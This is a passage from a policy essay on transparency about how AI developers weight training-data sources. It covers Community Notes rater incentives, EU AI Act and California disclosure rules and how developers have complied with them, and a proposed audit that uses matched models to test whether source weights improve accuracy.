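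The system also gives raters a reason to agree with each other. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that people who rate a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the note scores below −0.05. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes a filter that removes raters who keep disagreeing with the final decisions. These rules discourage careless rating, but they also reward people for guessing what others will think, which makes their ratings less independent.

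Organized groups can also exploit the system. The protections X has added include searching for groups of raters who act together and allowing time to collect more ratings on notes that have only provisionally passed (*Gaming Consensus*, 2026). Researchers can test the basic algorithm because X publishes its code, and a developer that used a similar method to weight sources should publish its code too.

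To adapt the method, a developer could ask people from different camps to check an outlet's claims on one subject, and raise the outlet's weight if they agreed that the claims were accurate. If they didn't agree, the outlet should keep an ordinary weight, so that neither camp could silence it by refusing to approve it.

### What outsiders can inspect now

The European Union has some of the most detailed disclosure rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The rules have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual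 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For websites that a developer crawls itself, the template requires a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If other crawls are as concentrated in a few domains as OpenWebText, the list should cover most of the text. Soon after the template came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear how developers should measure the size of the content or whether to count text and images separately.

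Such a list would reveal very little about source weights. The Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources, and it lets developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Two developers who crawl the same sites could publish identical lists even if one trains on medical journals seven times and forums once, and the other does the opposite.

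A developer that uses Common Crawl doesn't have to list the domains in it, because it counts as a public dataset under the template. A developer that uses only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part. This is the template's nearest equivalent to a rule on disclosing source weights. The section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content, but explicitly excludes selecting data to make a model more capable.

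Developers were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries as of August 7, none of which listed the specific websites the developer had crawled. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that later that month the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries.

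*GPAI Training Transparency*, an online list that the AI Accountability Lab keeps updating, now covers 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for how useful it would be to people trying to exercise their rights, such as copyright holders.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
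| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

These grades apply to the summaries, not the reliability of the sources. A developer that trained a model entirely on propaganda could get an A by listing all of it properly.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering source weighting because it requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and why. But according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define how detailed it must be. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that rules like these leave the practices, standards and reasons behind the datasets hidden.

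Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that developers should disclose how they filter their data, and notes that they often object on trade secret grounds. Some secrecy also helps security, because a full list of weights would show attackers which websites are worth buying. Developers could meet both concerns by showing the weights to auditors in confidence, but this would help the public only if the auditors were free to publish what they found. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

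Outsiders can learn much more from open corpora. In Dolma 3, for example, researchers can count a newspaper's pages and work out which kinds of page the filter favours. But they can't learn from this what weights OpenAI or Google uses.

### An audit that would reveal the effect of weights

Even a complete list of weights would not show how they change a model's beliefs. The AI Office can evaluate a finished model if a developer's answers to its questions are inadequate, but the results could not separate the effect of the weights from everything else in training. To do that, auditors would need matched models that differ only in their weights. An audit could work as follows:

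1. Freeze a corpus on a certain date, such as the end of 2024, and fix the source weights using only information available by then.
2. Train some models with these weights, some without weights, and some with the same weights shuffled at random among the sources. Keep everything else the same, including post-training, and train several models of each kind to allow for chance.
3. Draw claims at random from those that sources disputed before the cut-off and that later evidence has settled. Have a panel from different countries and political parties agree on the answers.
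4. Ask every model about the claims in several languages, without naming any sources, and record the probability it gives to the correct answer.

The test includes shuffled weights because weighting might help for reasons unrelated to reliability. In the MeCo experiments, for example, random strings worked as well as real web domains. If shuffled weights improved the answers just as much, the developer could not attribute the improvement to its judgement of the sources.

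If the claims were settled after the cut-off, the models can't have memorized the answers, and nobody could have adjusted the weights to fit them. The claims should be about things that were already true or false at the cut-off, such as whether a painkiller raised the risk of a heart condition, and not about things no source could have known, such as the winner of a later election.

Choosing the test cases at random also matters, because weights that favour institutions would look very bad if tested only on famous reversals, such as the cause of ulcers, and very good if tested only on conspiracy theories.

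The test would need questions about many claims. Suppose weighting changes a model's answer to one question in ten, and the new answer is right in 60% of those cases and the old one in 40%. The model's accuracy then rises by two percentage points. With 200 questions, the weighted model would be right in 12 of the 20 disagreements, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 questions, it would be right in 120 of 200, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good only about three times in a thousand.

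Auditors should report the results separately for each subject and language, because a gain on medical questions in English could hide a loss on political questions in Khmer. They should also count how often the weights led a model to reject a minority view that turned out to be right. Using small models would make the audit affordable, but at least one comparison should use larger ones, because some harms can fail to show up in small models, as happened with the English-only quality classifier.

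Outsiders with enough computing power could run this audit on an open corpus today. For a commercial corpus, the developer would have to train the models itself. In that case, the auditors should keep the questions secret until training is finished and have a contract that lets them publish the results even if the weights made the answers worse.
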